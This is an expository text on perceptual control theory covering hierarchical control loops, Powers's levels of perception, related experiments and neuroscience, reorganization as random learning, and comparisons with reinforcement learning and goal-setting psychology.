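The higher loops also compensate for faults in the lower ones. If the first hand is weak and always ends up 1 unit below its target, the higher loops settle at u = 5.5 and v = 1.5. This sets the targets at 7 and 4, so the hands still end up at 6 and 4.

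This works only if the connections have the right signs. In Marken's rule, the higher loop's output must raise the lower target if a rise in the lower perception raises the higher perception, and reduce the target if that rise reduces the higher perception. If the connections from v had the opposite signs, so that r₁ = u − v and r₂ = u + v, a rise in v would reduce the difference, which would increase the error and make v rise faster. The sum would settle at 10 while the hands moved apart without limit.

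The sizes of the connections matter less. If r₁ = 2u + v and r₂ = u − v, the outputs settle at u = 3.33 and v = −0.67, but the hands still end up at 6 and 4.

Marken's model uses the same weights in both directions, and a little algebra shows why this is a safe choice. Let W be the table of weights by which lower perceptions p contribute to higher ones, so that the higher perceptions are Wp. The lower targets are then r = Wᵀo, where o stands for the higher outputs and Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. If the outputs accumulate at a rate k, and the lower loops keep p equal to r, the lower targets change according to

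dr/dt = kWᵀ(q − Wr)

where q stands for the higher reference values. This is the rule for steepest descent on the summed squared error of the higher loops. The lower targets always move in the direction that reduces this error fastest, so the loops can find the solution without comparing alternatives. The error need not fall to zero, however. If two higher loops control nearly the same perception but have different targets, they will be in conflict.

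### A working model with three layers

Marken reports that Fowler and Turvey claimed in 1978 that a two-level hierarchy of this kind could not achieve two different goals at the same time. The tray is a counterexample. Marken built a larger hierarchy in a spreadsheet, partly because he thought such mistakes had led other researchers to reject control models without trying them.

Marken's model has four loops at each of three levels. The bottom loops control four inputs, each under its own disturbance. The middle loops control sums and differences of those inputs. The top loops mostly control relationships, such as whether one middle perception is greater than another. For these, the perceptual signal is 1 if the relationship holds and −1 if it does not. With disturbances of 50 units in either direction, the model settled with an average error of 0.01 at the bottom, 0.14 in the middle and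 zero at the top. Marken intended it only to show that the arrangement works, not to represent any particular behaviour.

An experimenter who learns how disturbances affect the model's output can produce any output by choosing the right disturbances, but only while the model's goals, its top reference values, stay the same. If those values change, the same disturbances produce different behaviour. Marken points out that standard psychological research would count this difference as random error.

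Layers make the test for the controlled variable harder to use. Marken divided the variance expected without control by the observed variance, so a variable nobody controls should score about 1. In his model, even combinations of inputs that no loop controlled often scored close to 150, and the controlled ones scored only two to three times as high, because if the bottom loops hold every input steady, any combination of the inputs will be steady too. It helps to observe a change in a higher target. If the person holding the tray changes the target for the difference from 2 to 4, the hands move to 7 and 3 while their sum stays at 10. A combination that stays constant while its inputs move is a better candidate for a higher controlled variable.

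### Why higher loops are usually slower

A higher loop can act only through the loops below it, which take time to respond. If it keeps adjusting their targets before they have responded to the last adjustment, it will go on correcting an error that its earlier adjustments would have removed, and overshoot.

The simplest case has one higher loop acting through one lower loop, both with the same perceptual signal. Let the lower loop close the gap to its target at a rate a, and let the higher loop, with reference value R, accumulate its error at a rate k:

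dp/dt = a(r − p)

dr/dt = k(R − p)

After a change in R, the perception p reaches its new value without overshooting only if the higher loop's rate, k, is at most a quarter of the lower loop's rate, a. If the two rates are equal, p overshoots by 16 per cent, and if k is four times a, by 44 per cent. Adding a third loop that sets R by accumulating its own error makes the swings worse, and if all three rates are equal, they never die out.

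Marken therefore made his higher loops slower. At each step, one unit of error adds 0.07 to the output of a bottom loop, 0.015 to a middle loop's and 0.005 to a top loop's. The slower loops can have a higher long-run gain (500 at the top against 70 at the bottom), which makes their control more precise. He invites readers to give all the levels the same speed and warns that some changes of this kind will make the numbers grow too large for the cells.

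The rule that higher loops run more slowly than lower ones applies only to loops that act through one another. For example, a reader can correct a misread word much faster than the body can correct its temperature, although recognising words is surely more complex.

### Powers's eleven levels

The loop and the hierarchy are general ideas, but Powers also proposed eleven specific levels of perception that people control, starting with the simplest. The examples below are from driving.

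| Level | Example | Support for its place in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intensity | The brightness of a brake light | Physiological |
| 2. Sensation | The redness of the light | Physiological |
| 3. Configuration | The outline of the car ahead | Behavioural, some physiological |
| 4. Transition | How fast the gap to that car is closing | Behavioural, some physiological |
| 5. Event | One car overtaking another | Conjecture |
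| 6. Relationship | Being between the lane markings | Conjecture |
| 7. Category | A lorry, as opposed to a bus | Conjecture |
| 8. Sequence | Mirror, then signal, then turn | Behavioural |
| 9. Program | Taking the next exit if this one is closed | Conjecture |
| 10. Principle | Leaving other people enough room | Conjecture |
| 11. System concept | Being a responsible driver | Conjecture |

The first two levels are close to ordinary sensory physiology. Receptors in the eye respond to the intensity of light, and the visual system combines their signals into colours. This shows that both kinds of signal exist and that the colour signals depend on the intensity signals, but not that people control them.

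People can clearly control relationships, as Powers's participants did when they kept two bars level with each other. But this does not show that relationships have their own layer, above events and below categories.

Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, tested the order of three of the levels. Sixteen students watched objects appear one at a time at four positions around a circle. The objects were circles or squares, they moved clockwise or anticlockwise, and their sizes followed the order small, medium, large or small, large, medium. At random times, the program switched one of these features to its alternative, and pressing the mouse button switched it back. The students tried to keep one feature in its target state, such as clockwise motion, for as much of the trial as possible.

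If higher perceptions take longer to form, students should lose control of them first when the display speeds up. Marken and colleagues found this pattern in the data from fourteen students, after excluding two who had scored below chance on several trials. When each frame lasted 50 milliseconds, the students controlled shape better than motion, and motion better than sequence. Their control of motion improved at 100 milliseconds and again at 200, but their control of sequence did not improve significantly until the frames lasted 450 milliseconds.

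The researchers present this as evidence against theories in which the brain controls its motor output. They argue that such theories predict equal performance for all three features, because the button press was the same in every condition. But a theory of that kind could add that complex patterns take longer to recognise, which, as the researchers note, earlier studies had found. In the researchers' model, each of the three loops sends its error straight to the button instead of setting the target of a loop below. The experiment therefore supports the order in which people form these three perceptions, but it does not test whether higher loops set the targets of lower ones.

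### Two hands and three lines

Marken's best-known experiment on the hierarchy, *Perceptual organization of behavior* (1986), is about coordination. Six volunteers saw three lines side by side on a screen and held a paddle in each hand. One paddle moved the left line and the other the middle line. They had to keep both gaps between the lines at 2 centimetres while the computer pushed the lines about.

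The middle line borders both gaps. If the right line drifts 1 centimetre to the right, the middle line has to follow it to restore the right-hand gap. This widens the left-hand gap, so the left line has to follow as well, and both hands move together. In Marken's model the two outputs are independent, and they appear linked only because one of them disturbs the gap that the other is controlling. Many researchers instead explain patterns like this by "coordinative structures", groups of muscles that the nervous system constrains to act as a unit.

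The volunteers also kept control when Marken changed the connection between the paddles and the lines. Their behaviour typically correlated with the model's at about 0.99.

As in the tracking experiments, a correlation this high may show only that the volunteers and the model both controlled well. It is even weaker evidence for layers. Marken later noted that a spreadsheet with two levels and two loops at each level can produce this kind of coordination, but a single level with one loop for each gap could too. An experimenter could look for evidence of a second level by disturbing something that a lower loop should control, such as hand position, and seeing whether people correct it sooner than they correct the gap.

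The experiment is more informative about coordination, which a follow-up, *Degrees of Freedom in Behavior*, examines further. People controlled a cursor that could move in two dimensions. With suitable disturbances, their movements fell into a one-dimensional pattern that looked like a coordinative structure. If the brain had tied the two dimensions together, disturbing the cursor in one should have produced a response in the other. This happened only when the task itself linked the dimensions of action and perception.

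### Layers in the brain

Most neuroscientists would agree that the brain controls movement in layers. A 2025 review, *Emergent Aspects of the Integration of Sensory and Motor Functions*, describes lower levels of motor control as partly autonomous and more complex movements as involving more of the brain. PCT's more distinctive claim is that the signals passed down through these layers are reference values for perceptions.

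Henry Yin's laboratory at Duke University has looked for such signals in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help control movement. Barter, Li and colleagues (2015) propose in *Beyond reward prediction errors* that part of the basal ganglia is a loop that controls the velocity of body movements. The striatum, the loop's input region, compares the perceived velocity with a reference value. The circuit accumulates the resulting error into an output that sets position targets for loops lower in the brain. Raising the head at 2 centimetres per second, for example, would require the output to raise the target head position by 2 centimetres every second. In Powers's terms, a loop for transitions would be setting the targets of loops for configurations.

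To test part of this idea, Barter and colleagues recorded from 106 probable dopamine neurons in mice that were free to move on a small platform. A tone signaled that a drop of sugar solution was coming. The firing of 97 of the neurons correlated with the velocity or acceleration of the head in a particular direction. These correlations held throughout the session, including the long waits between trials, and looked similar when the mice were avoiding a puff of air instead of approaching sugar. The researchers argue that this counts against the popular view that dopamine neurons signal the difference between expected and actual reward. They think dopamine sets the gain of the velocity loop.

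Correlations cannot show which signal in the loop a neuron carries. When control is good, the perceived velocity is almost the same as the reference value, so a neuron that carries either one will show the same correlation with movement. An experimenter could tell them apart by resisting the movement, which would reduce the perceived velocity but leave the reference value unchanged, at least at first.

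Barter and colleagues also used light to make dopamine neurons fire. The mice moved, which shows that activity in these neurons can cause movement. But when the team varied the frequency of stimulation from 11 to 25 pulses per second, neither the speed nor the distance of the movements changed significantly. If dopamine sets the gain, one might expect more frequent stimulation to produce faster movement. With only four stimulated mice, though, the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

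Báez‐Cordero, Ortega‐Romero and colleagues have since found similar signals at the output of the basal ganglia (*Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output*, 2026). They recorded 731 neurons in three rats trained to run on a treadmill. The neurons' firing was related mainly to the rats' position and speed. Only about 15 per cent of individual neurons passed a strict test for this relation, but only about 0.5 per cent would have passed by chance.

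The same rats then learned to press levers, a movement of only a few centimetres. The neurons' range of firing rates adjusted to the smaller range of movement. This is consistent with a general signal for position and velocity, but it complicates the idea that the signal is a reference value. If the same firing rate can represent half a treadmill in one task and half a lever press in the other, the lower loops need another signal to specify the scale.

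The usual account of the basal ganglia is different. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* describes output neurons that fire constantly, inhibiting the brain's motor centres. An action begins when some of these neurons fall silent and release the centre they were inhibiting. On this account, the output works as a gate, whereas a reference value would have to vary continuously with the intended movement.

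Some recent findings favour a continuous signal. In the preprint *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, Ruan and Yin (2026) altered the firing of the output neurons while mice reached with a forelimb. A 12.5-millisecond pause in firing was enough to abort the movement. A burst of the same length made the reach faster and changed its path, but the sequence of movements stayed the same. A simple gate would not reshape a movement in this way, but a direct motor command could, so the result does not show whether the signal carries reference values or motor commands.

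Other researchers interpret basal ganglia output differently. Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025), in *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements*, found that individual output neurons in mice change their firing in detailed ways during particular forelimb movements. They conclude that the signals permit some movements and suppress others. *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* suggests that this output acts as changing weights on activity in the areas that receive it. A layered control system is one plausible reading of the neural evidence, but nobody has yet shown that a signal in this circuit is a reference value.

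### Are the upper levels specific enough to test?

Supporters of PCT use the hierarchy to explain much more than movement. A 2011 commentary, *Control of perception should be operationalized as a fundamental property*, proposes a hierarchical network of loops as a model of complex cognitive control. But the evidence for the hierarchy comes almost entirely from its lower half, and critics can fairly object that Powers described the upper levels too loosely to be tested.

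The list of levels has varied. Marken (1990) goes straight from categories to programs, leaving out sequence, the highest of the three levels he tested in 2013. In *Levels of HPCT*, a sympathetic note on the hierarchical version of the theory, Nickols (2016) says that Powers "speculated" about the levels.

A more basic problem is defining the perceptual signal that a loop for "being a responsible driver" needs, which is as hard as defining one for a successful career. The loop also needs connections with the right signs, but when a driver falls short of that ideal, it is not clear which principles should change or in which direction.

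Marken's top level solves a small part of this problem. Its relationships are either true or false, yet continuous outputs can control them. If one quantity should be greater than another but is not, the loop raises the target of the first and lowers the target of the second until the relationship holds. The same method might work for other yes-or-no perceptions if the modeller can say which changes at lower levels would turn a no into a yes. Those changes are easy to identify for a relationship between two quantities, but for a category or a program they may depend on the circumstances.

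Some of the ordering could still be tested. If categories come above relationships, people should lose control of a category before they lose control of a relationship as a display speeds up. It is much harder to design a display in which someone could control a principle such as honesty.

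## Conflict, learning and where the targets come from

In PCT, two loops conflict when they require different values of the same variable. For example, one loop can control a tray's height while another controls its tilt because they act through two hands. If one hand gets stuck, both loops have to act through the other, and they may require it to be in different positions.

### Two demands on one hand

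In the tray example, the targets were 10 for the sum of the hands' heights and 2 for their difference, and the hands came to rest at 6 and 4. Suppose the second hand now slips to 3 and sticks there. The first hand would have to rise to 7 to restore the sum, but drop to 5 to restore the difference. It stays at 6, leaving errors of +1 in the sum and −1 in the difference.

Both higher loops keep accumulating their errors. At every step, the output u of the sum loop rises by 0.25 and the output v of the difference loop falls by 0.25. The first hand's target is u + v, so the changes cancel and the hand does not move. The stuck hand's target is u − v, which climbs by 0.5 a step while the hand stays where it is. After 40 steps, u has gone from 5 to 15 and v from 1 to −9. If the hand then comes free, it shoots up towards a target of 24, and the loops need several more steps to bring it back to 4.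 Engineers call this build-up "windup" and usually limit how far an output can accumulate. If u reached such a limit first, v would keep falling until the first hand was at 5, where the difference loop reaches its target but the sum loop does not.

Loops that don't accumulate their errors also waste effort in a conflict. With outputs proportional to error and a gain of 100, u would settle at about 103 and v at −97, just to hold the hand slightly below 6. Doubling both gains nearly doubles these outputs and hardly moves the hand. So high gain, which normally improves control, increases the effort wasted in a conflict. Powers and colleagues similarly argue that when people cooperate, the more important the goal is to them and the more skilfully they control, the smaller the difference in their perceptions or goals that will bring them into conflict.

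The lower loop works normally throughout. If something pushes the first hand down, the loop brings it back to 6. Powers and colleagues call a compromise value like this a "virtual reference signal". An experimenter who applied the test for the controlled variable would find that the person controls the hand's height at 6, although neither higher loop reaches its target at that height.

Control loops can share the same muscles and still all meet their targets. In 1979, Powers simulated three muscles pulling on one point in different directions. Three higher loops controlled the horizontal force, the vertical force and the total tension, and each acted through all three muscles. Because the loops set three independent requirements for three tensions, exactly one combination of tensions satisfies them all. In one run, the targets were −30, 40 and 175, which require tensions of about 54, 89 and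 32.

If the target for total tension drops to 40, the algebra gives the third muscle a tension of −13. Muscles cannot push, so this one goes slack. The vertical loop can then reach its target only if the other two tensions add up to 80, while the total-tension loop can reach its target only if they add up to 40. With these two force targets, any total-tension target below 80 causes a conflict. The connections between the loops are the same as before, so whether goals conflict can depend on their values as well as on those connections.

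Powers and colleagues describe someone who wants to be a good person, and so tries to be both firm and accommodating, but meets a situation that allows only one. They argue that people tend to attend to the level where such a conflict occurs, but can resolve it permanently only at the level that sets the incompatible goals. In the method of levels, a psychotherapy based on this reasoning, the therapist directs the client's attention to higher-level goals.

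The tray example partly supports them. Changing the target for the difference from 2 to 4 ends the conflict at once, because a first hand at 7 then satisfies both loops, whereas adjusting the gains would only shift the compromise. But freeing the stuck hand, a change at the lowest level, would also work. Similarly, people in conflict sometimes need more resources, such as money or a second car, rather than different goals.

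### Random change until the error goes away

The loops described so far had suitable connections from the start. But a baby has no loop for steering a car, and PCT holds that genes supply only a skeleton of levels. In *E-coli reorganization principle*, Powers (2003) argues that whatever organizes the rest must be very simple, because it has to work from birth or even earlier, before the baby has any of the skills that higher levels provide.

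Powers proposed that control loops change through a process called reorganization. The body has intrinsic variables, such as core temperature and blood glucose, with inherited reference values. While any of them is off target, the connections of the control loops change at random. The changes are faster when the error is larger. They stop when behaviour happens to bring the variables back to their reference values, and start again if the error returns. Powers, Clark and McFarland took the idea from Ashby and included it in their 1960 article.

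Powers (2009), in *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back*, calls the concept of reorganization irrefutable, because if changes continue until the error disappears, the arrangement that lasts will be one that removes the error. But he adds that this works only if random changes find such an arrangement before the organism dies, and for about twenty years he could not show that they would. If two connection weights must each land in the right tenth of their range, a system that jumps to a new random pair each time will succeed about once in 100 tries. With fourteen weights, it will succeed about once in 100 trillion. Powers admits that during those years it was tempting to use reorganization to explain away any difficulty in the theory.

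### Borrowing an algorithm from bacteria

A 1980 book by the biochemist Daniel Koshland gave Powers a more efficient kind of random change. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating long, thin filaments called flagella. *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State Behavior* describes how this works. When the flagella turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and the cell swims more or less straight. When one or more of them turn clockwise, they leave the bundle and the cell tumbles into a random new direction. The cell is too small to compare the concentration of food at its two ends, so it measures the concentration as it swims. It tumbles later if the concentration is rising and sooner if it is falling, so it travels further in good directions than in bad ones. Biologists call this movement chemotaxis.

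To turn chemotaxis into a learning procedure, Powers replaced the position of the bacterium with the connection weights of a control system:

1. Give each weight a small rate of change, picked at random.
2. Let all the weights change steadily at these rates. This corresponds to swimming in a straight line.
3. Check whether the error is rising or falling, averaged over a period much longer than the behaviour takes to respond.
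4. If the error is falling, carry on.
5. If it is rising, pick a new set of rates at random (a tumble) and return to step 2.
6. Slow the changes down as the error shrinks, and stop when it is gone.

The new directions are random, and all the progress comes from the timing of the tumbles. In one model with two variables, Powers found this method 50 to 70 times more efficient than jumping at random, and he says the advantage grows rapidly with more variables.

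Powers also wrote a program in which the user plays the bacterium. A dot moves across the screen in a straight line, and each tap of the space bar sends it in a random new direction. He reports that users always get the dot to the target, on average at least half as fast as if they could steer it. Marken and Powers had published research on this kind of task in 1989. The task is a problem for a theory in which rewards strengthen the responses that precede them, because the same tap can send the dot towards the target or away from it, so strengthening the tap would not help. But a learner could use reward to discover the rule "tap when the dot is getting further away", so the task does not rule out learning from reward in general.

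### Fourteen joints

Powers (2008) applied the procedure to a simulated arm in his book *Living Control Systems III*. Fourteen loops each perceive one joint angle and act to keep it at a reference value. At the start, every loop's output moves all fourteen joints, so each loop disturbs the other thirteen. The procedure adjusts the 196 weights that connect outputs to joints. By the end, most of the cross-connections have disappeared, and each loop can move its own joint without interfering with the rest.

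In the simulation's local mode, each loop adjusts its own fourteen weights according to its own error. In the global mode, a single number that combines all fourteen errors determines when all 196 weights tumble. Both modes work, and Powers reports that the local one is slightly faster. In an appendix to the book, the mathematician Richard Kennaway pointed out that a control system can optimize itself this way without any knowledge of its environment.

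This is a substantial result because the procedure removes conflicts among many loops without any information about how the arm works. But the result covers only part of the theory. Powers specified in advance what each loop perceived, so the loops only had to learn what to do with their outputs. The loops were all on one level, and their own control error drove the changes, rather than error in an intrinsic variable such as blood glucose.

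By 2009, Powers preferred to think of all reorganization as local. In the original version, hunger could cause random changes anywhere in the hierarchy, including in walking loops that already worked well. In the revised version, a persistent error reorganizes only the system where it occurs, or perhaps that system's level of the hierarchy. If blood glucose falls and the body's reserves cannot restore it, higher systems register hunger and use learned ways of finding food. If those fail, the food-seeking systems reorganize until the animal finds food or starves.

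This protects the loops that work, but it makes the third step of the algorithm harder. A bacterium finds out almost immediately whether a new direction is good, but an animal that changes how it forages may have to wait hours for the effect on its hunger. If it has to average over several meals, it can test only a few changes a week.

### What happens with more weights

A brain or a modern neural network has far more than 196 weights. Powers also used the procedure to solve simultaneous equations. It slowed as he added variables, but he found it still respectably fast with 50.

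The trend can be seen in a simple case where the error depends only on the distance between the current weights and the best ones, and the system abandons every bad direction immediately and follows every good one until the distance stops shrinking. With N weights, the share of the movement that initially goes towards the best weights is about √(2/(πN)) on average, and each good run reduces the squared distance by about 1/N of its value.

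| Number of weights | Share of movement towards the best weights | Good runs needed to cut the distance tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 3 |
| 14 | 22% | 58 |
| 50 | 11% | 220 |
| 196 | 6% | 900 |
| 1 billion | 0.003% | 4.6 billion |

The first row fits Powers's estimate that users of his program reach the target at least half as fast as they could by steering. The last row shows why nobody trains large neural networks this way. A gradient method calculates how the error changes with each weight, then moves all the weights in the direction that reduces it fastest. In this simple case that direction leads straight to the best weights, so a single run is enough. Gradient methods need many more steps when the error surface has long, narrow valleys, but they still use information about every weight at once. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks, takes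 only a few times as much computation as running the network, however many weights there are.

An animal cannot make full use of this advantage, because to compute a gradient it would have to trace each connection's effect on the error, partly through its muscles and the outside world. Chemotaxis needs only a signal that shows whether the error is rising or falling. Reorganization can also succeed with a wide range of weights. In Powers's 1979 simulation, the loops controlled well even though each connection from a higher loop to a lower one had a strength of only 1, 0 or −1.

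According to the table, splitting one search over 196 weights into fourteen separate searches over fourteen weights each should also make it much faster. But Powers found only a small difference between his two modes, so the simple case is a rough guide at best.

### Where the highest targets come from

Most loops in the hierarchy get their reference values from the loops above them, but the loops at the top have none above them. Carey, Mansell and Tai (2014) note in *A biopsychosocial model based on negative feedback and control* that no one can set the reference values of these top loops from outside either.

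In PCT, these targets come from heredity and reorganization. Genes fix the reference values of the intrinsic variables. The highest learned loops keep whatever reference values they had when the intrinsic error last subsided. On this account, a person tries to be honest because a hierarchy with that goal kept the intrinsic variables close enough to their targets.

A common objection is that this leaves the perception itself unexplained. A loop for honesty needs a perceptual signal and the right output connections as well as a target. Reorganization would have to find all three together, because none of them reduces error without the others. The simulated arm does not answer this objection, since its loops had their perceptions from the start.

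Powers and colleagues do describe one case in which reorganization changes what a loop perceives. An animal shivers when its core temperature falls. If cold air regularly reaches its skin a few seconds earlier, random changes may eventually connect the signal from the skin to the temperature loop. The animal then starts shivering before its core cools. This keeps the intrinsic error small, so the changes stop. If a tone regularly comes before the cold air, and shivering has not removed the error completely, the animal may start to shiver at the tone. This is how they explain classical conditioning, which Pavlov studied in dogs. But this reorganization only adds an existing signal to an existing loop, which is far easier than constructing a new kind of perception.

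In 2009, Powers tentatively suggested that entirely new levels begin to form when the highest existing level can no longer control its perceptions, as pools of uncommitted neurons start to build new loops above it. He added that the right types of neurons must already exist, and that evolution determines which higher levels an organism can acquire. His answer explains when a new level forms, but leaves most of the explanation of what that level perceives to evolution. Powers claimed only that he might be near a solution. In a 2013 email, he also wondered how a reorganizing system could recognize that a nerve signal was an error signal at all, and said he did not know.

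### Learning from error and learning from reward

Reinforcement learning starts from reward. In psychology, the basic idea is that an animal repeats behaviour that has had good results. In machine learning, an agent receives a number called the reward and adjusts its policy to collect more of it over time.

Powers and colleagues describe reorganization as the polar opposite of reinforcement. In reinforcement theory, good results make a behaviour more frequent, whereas in PCT a lack of something makes behaviour change until the lack is gone. They also disagree with reinforcement theorists about what an animal learns. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever with its left paw may use its right paw next time, or back into the lever. According to PCT, the rat has learned a control loop for the result and uses whatever movement brings it about.

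Their best evidence comes from experiments by Collier and colleagues, in which rats earned all their food by pressing a lever. The rats ate 20 to 25 grams a day whether a gram took 20 presses or 1,000. At 1,000 presses per gram, they had to press at least 20,000 times a day. If food simply strengthened pressing, rats that got less food per press should have pressed less.

These findings count against the idea that reward strengthens particular movements. They are much less of a problem for reinforcement learning as computer scientists now use the term. A policy can respond to the rat's position by using whichever paw is nearer. An agent for which food is worth less as it gets full would also work harder when food took more effort to get. The contrast in what drives learning is also partly a matter of wording, because many reinforcement learning algorithms change the policy in response to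 the difference between expected and actual reward, and the policy settles once the actual reward matches the expected reward.

A PCT loop has a separate reference value, which a higher loop can change at any moment without new learning. A simple policy trained to reach one place has no input that sets its target, so sending it to another place usually requires more training.

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin combined the two approaches in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They define drive, D, as a measure of how far the body's internal state is from its set points, and the reward of an outcome as how much it reduces D. For example, suppose a single variable has a set point of 10, and D is the squared distance from it. If a meal adds 3 units, an animal at 4 moves to 7, so D falls from 36 to 9 and the reward is 27. The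 same meal has a reward of 9 for an animal at 7, and −3 for an animal at 9, which it pushes past the set point. Powers had objected that reinforcement theory could not explain why food rewards only a hungry animal. Defining reward as a reduction in D explains this, because food reduces D only when the animal is below its set point.

The definition also ties the pursuit of reward to stability. Let D₀ be the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on the drive at later steps, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which the agent discounts reward for each step of delay. The reward at each step is the drop in D, and the discounted rewards add up to

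D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so it can collect more reward only by keeping later deviations small. This depends on discounting. If γ were 1, the total would depend only on where the agent started and ended, regardless of how long it went hungry in between.

This reward is close to the signal that drives reorganization. A drop in D is a positive reward, and Powers's algorithm keeps changing the weights in the same direction as long as the error drops. One could therefore see reorganization as a crude form of reinforcement learning that uses the sign of the reward but ignores its size. The theories differ more in how the learner uses the signal. Keramati and Gutkin's agent learns how much reward each action brings in each state and chooses accordingly, whereas in PCT the reorganized loops produce actions without comparing them. Keramati and Gutkin's set points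 are also for bodily states, so their theory does not explain how a driver acquires a target for lane position.

### Managers and workers

In some machine learning systems, one trained network sets the targets of another. The idea goes back to Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), in which managers set tasks for sub-managers, who set tasks for the level below them. Sub-managers get a reward for completing their task, even if doing so doesn't serve the manager's goal. They don't need to know what the task is for, just as a reflex in the arm works without information about the lane.

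Later researchers used neural networks for both levels. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Vezhnevets and colleagues had a manager network specify a direction of change in an internal representation of the scene, and rewarded a worker network for moving in that direction. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Nachum and colleagues, describes an arrangement closer to PCT. The upper network specifies how the observed state should change, for example where a simulated robot's body should be relative to its current position. The lower network's penalty is the distance between the result and this target, which in Powers's terms is the size of the error.

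More recent systems apply the same division of labour to bodies that are harder to control. In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2025), Hansen and colleagues trained a lower network to make a simulated humanoid follow recorded human movements. An upper network receives visual input and sends commands to the lower one.

Much of this resembles Powers's hierarchy. The upper level specifies results and leaves the movements to the lower level, and it can change the target without retraining the lower level. In many of these systems it also acts less often, which gives the lower level time to respond.

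The lower networks are less like Powers's loops. Training rewards them for reducing an error, but they don't have to compute that error when they act. A lower network could subtract its observation from its target and act on the difference, or it could learn a separate response for each combination of observation and target. The two designs might behave alike during training but differ when an unfamiliar disturbance pushed the robot off course. The networks also learn by gradient methods instead of random tumbles, which affects the speed of learning more than the finished system.

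*Perceptual Context in Cognitive Hierarchies* (Hengst, Pagnucco and colleagues, 2018) describes a hand-designed framework in which the actions of a higher node select the policies of the nodes below, much as a higher loop in PCT sets the targets of lower loops. Higher nodes also pass down expectations, which can change what lower nodes perceive. In Powers's basic hierarchy, a higher loop can change a lower loop's target but not its perception. For example, if a symbol could be either an H or an A, and the letters around it are C and T, the framework's word node recognizes "CAT" and its letter node then identifies the symbol as an A.

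The most important difference from PCT is that the upper network in these trained hierarchies learns to maximize a reward that the designers chose. If the reward is one point for every coin the agent collects, the upper network will learn to keep sending the lower one after coins for as long as there are any. A PCT loop with a reference value of ten coins would stop at ten, and would get rid of an eleventh if it could. The lower network has a target of this kind, since going past it is as bad as falling short, but the upper network usually has none. A designer could give it one by using Keramati and Gutkin's reward, which turns negative once the agent has passed the set point. The upper network would then behave much more like a control loop, although it would still have learned to do so by maximizing a reward.

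## Whether people pursue long-term goals in this way

A student working towards a degree stops collecting credits on reaching the required number, much like the loop that stops at ten coins. Suppose the degree takes 180 credits and the university grants a transfer student 30 for earlier work. If the student controls the number of credits, the 30 act like the free pellets in Powers's example of the rat, and the student should earn 30 fewer. Most students presumably do. But a student who had worked out how to get the degree with the least work would also earn 30 fewer, so earning fewer doesn't show that a feedback loop is controlling the number. Most long-term goals also lack an official number to check progress against.

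Research on such goals comes mainly from personality and organizational psychologists, who usually work with looser versions of the theory than Powers's.

### Goals to be, goals to do, and feelings

The American psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier developed the best-known of these versions. The textbook chapter *Regulation Theories of Motivation*, from Texas Wesleyan University, groups it with other theories built around negative feedback loops, in which a discrepancy creates tension that motivates people to correct the discrepancy. Carver and Scheier took the hierarchy from Powers but concentrated on its upper part. "Be" goals, such as being an educated person, set "do" goals, such as finishing a degree, which set smaller ones, such as handing in Friday's essay. Be and do goals correspond roughly to principles and programs, two of Powers's eleven levels.

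Their main addition concerns feelings. They proposed a second loop, running alongside the first, that senses how fast the first loop's error is shrinking. If e is the size of the error and v is the rate of progress the person regards as adequate, the feeling depends on

−de/dt − v

On this account, people feel good when they progress faster than they expected and bad when they progress more slowly. For example, two doctoral students might both expect to write 500 words a day. One has 5,000 words left but writes only 200 a day, and the other has 50,000 left and writes 800 a day. The first student would feel bad, despite being nearly finished, and the second would feel good. If feelings depended on the error itself, which here is the number of words left, the first would feel good and the second bad.

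Powers's own theory has no second loop of this kind. He treated emotions as perceptions of the body's state, which changes when an error prepares the body for action.

In Carver and Scheier's version, a good feeling means that progress is faster than it needs to be, so the person should ease off, as a cruise control does on a downhill stretch. Psychologists call this coasting. In *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit*, Louro, Pieters and Zeelenberg (2007) examined it with a diary study of dieters and two experiments. They found that the effects of positive and negative emotions on behaviour could reverse depending on how close people were to the goal. A loop that senses only the rate of progress cannot produce this reversal by itself. In Louro and colleagues' model, people decide whether to try harder, coast, give up or switch goals based on changes in what they expect to achieve.

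Carver and Scheier also argue that expectations matter, because people who doubt they can reach a goal may abandon it. The simple loop doesn't allow for this, since a bigger error always produces more output, however hopeless the task.

### Raising the target after success

Albert Bandura, a Stanford psychologist, thought that a feedback loop was the wrong model of human motivation. In *Social Cognitive Theory of Self-Regulation*, Bandura (1991) objects that a person who behaved like one could not get started until feedback revealed a shortcoming, and would do nothing after meeting a standard. Real people, especially confident ones, tend to set a higher standard instead. He concludes that motivation involves producing discrepancies as well as reducing them.

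The objection about getting started is the weaker of the two. Bandura cites his 1983 experiment with Daniel Cervone, in which people put in more effort as soon as they adopted a goal, before they received any feedback. A feedback loop would do this too, because people who are just starting already know they have done nothing yet, so a new reference value creates an error at once. In the same experiment, a goal combined with feedback raised motivation substantially, while neither had a lasting effect alone. A loop would be expected to produce this result, since it needs both a reference value and a measure of progress to compute an error, but Bandura's theory also predicts it.

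In its objection about raising standards, *Goal Theory vs. Control Theory* compared the loop to a thermostat, which acts only to keep the deviation at zero. Klein, an organizational psychologist, replied that control theory is not limited to reducing discrepancies. The usual argument for this is that a higher loop in the hierarchy can create an error in a lower loop while reducing its own error.

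Suppose a runner covers 60 kilometres a week, and a higher loop has a reference value of 100. Each month the higher loop raises the lower loop's target by a quarter of the remaining gap. If the runner always meets the new target, the first three targets are 70, 77.5 and 83.1 kilometres. Anyone who observed only the lower loop would see a person who responds to every success by setting a higher target, as Bandura describes.

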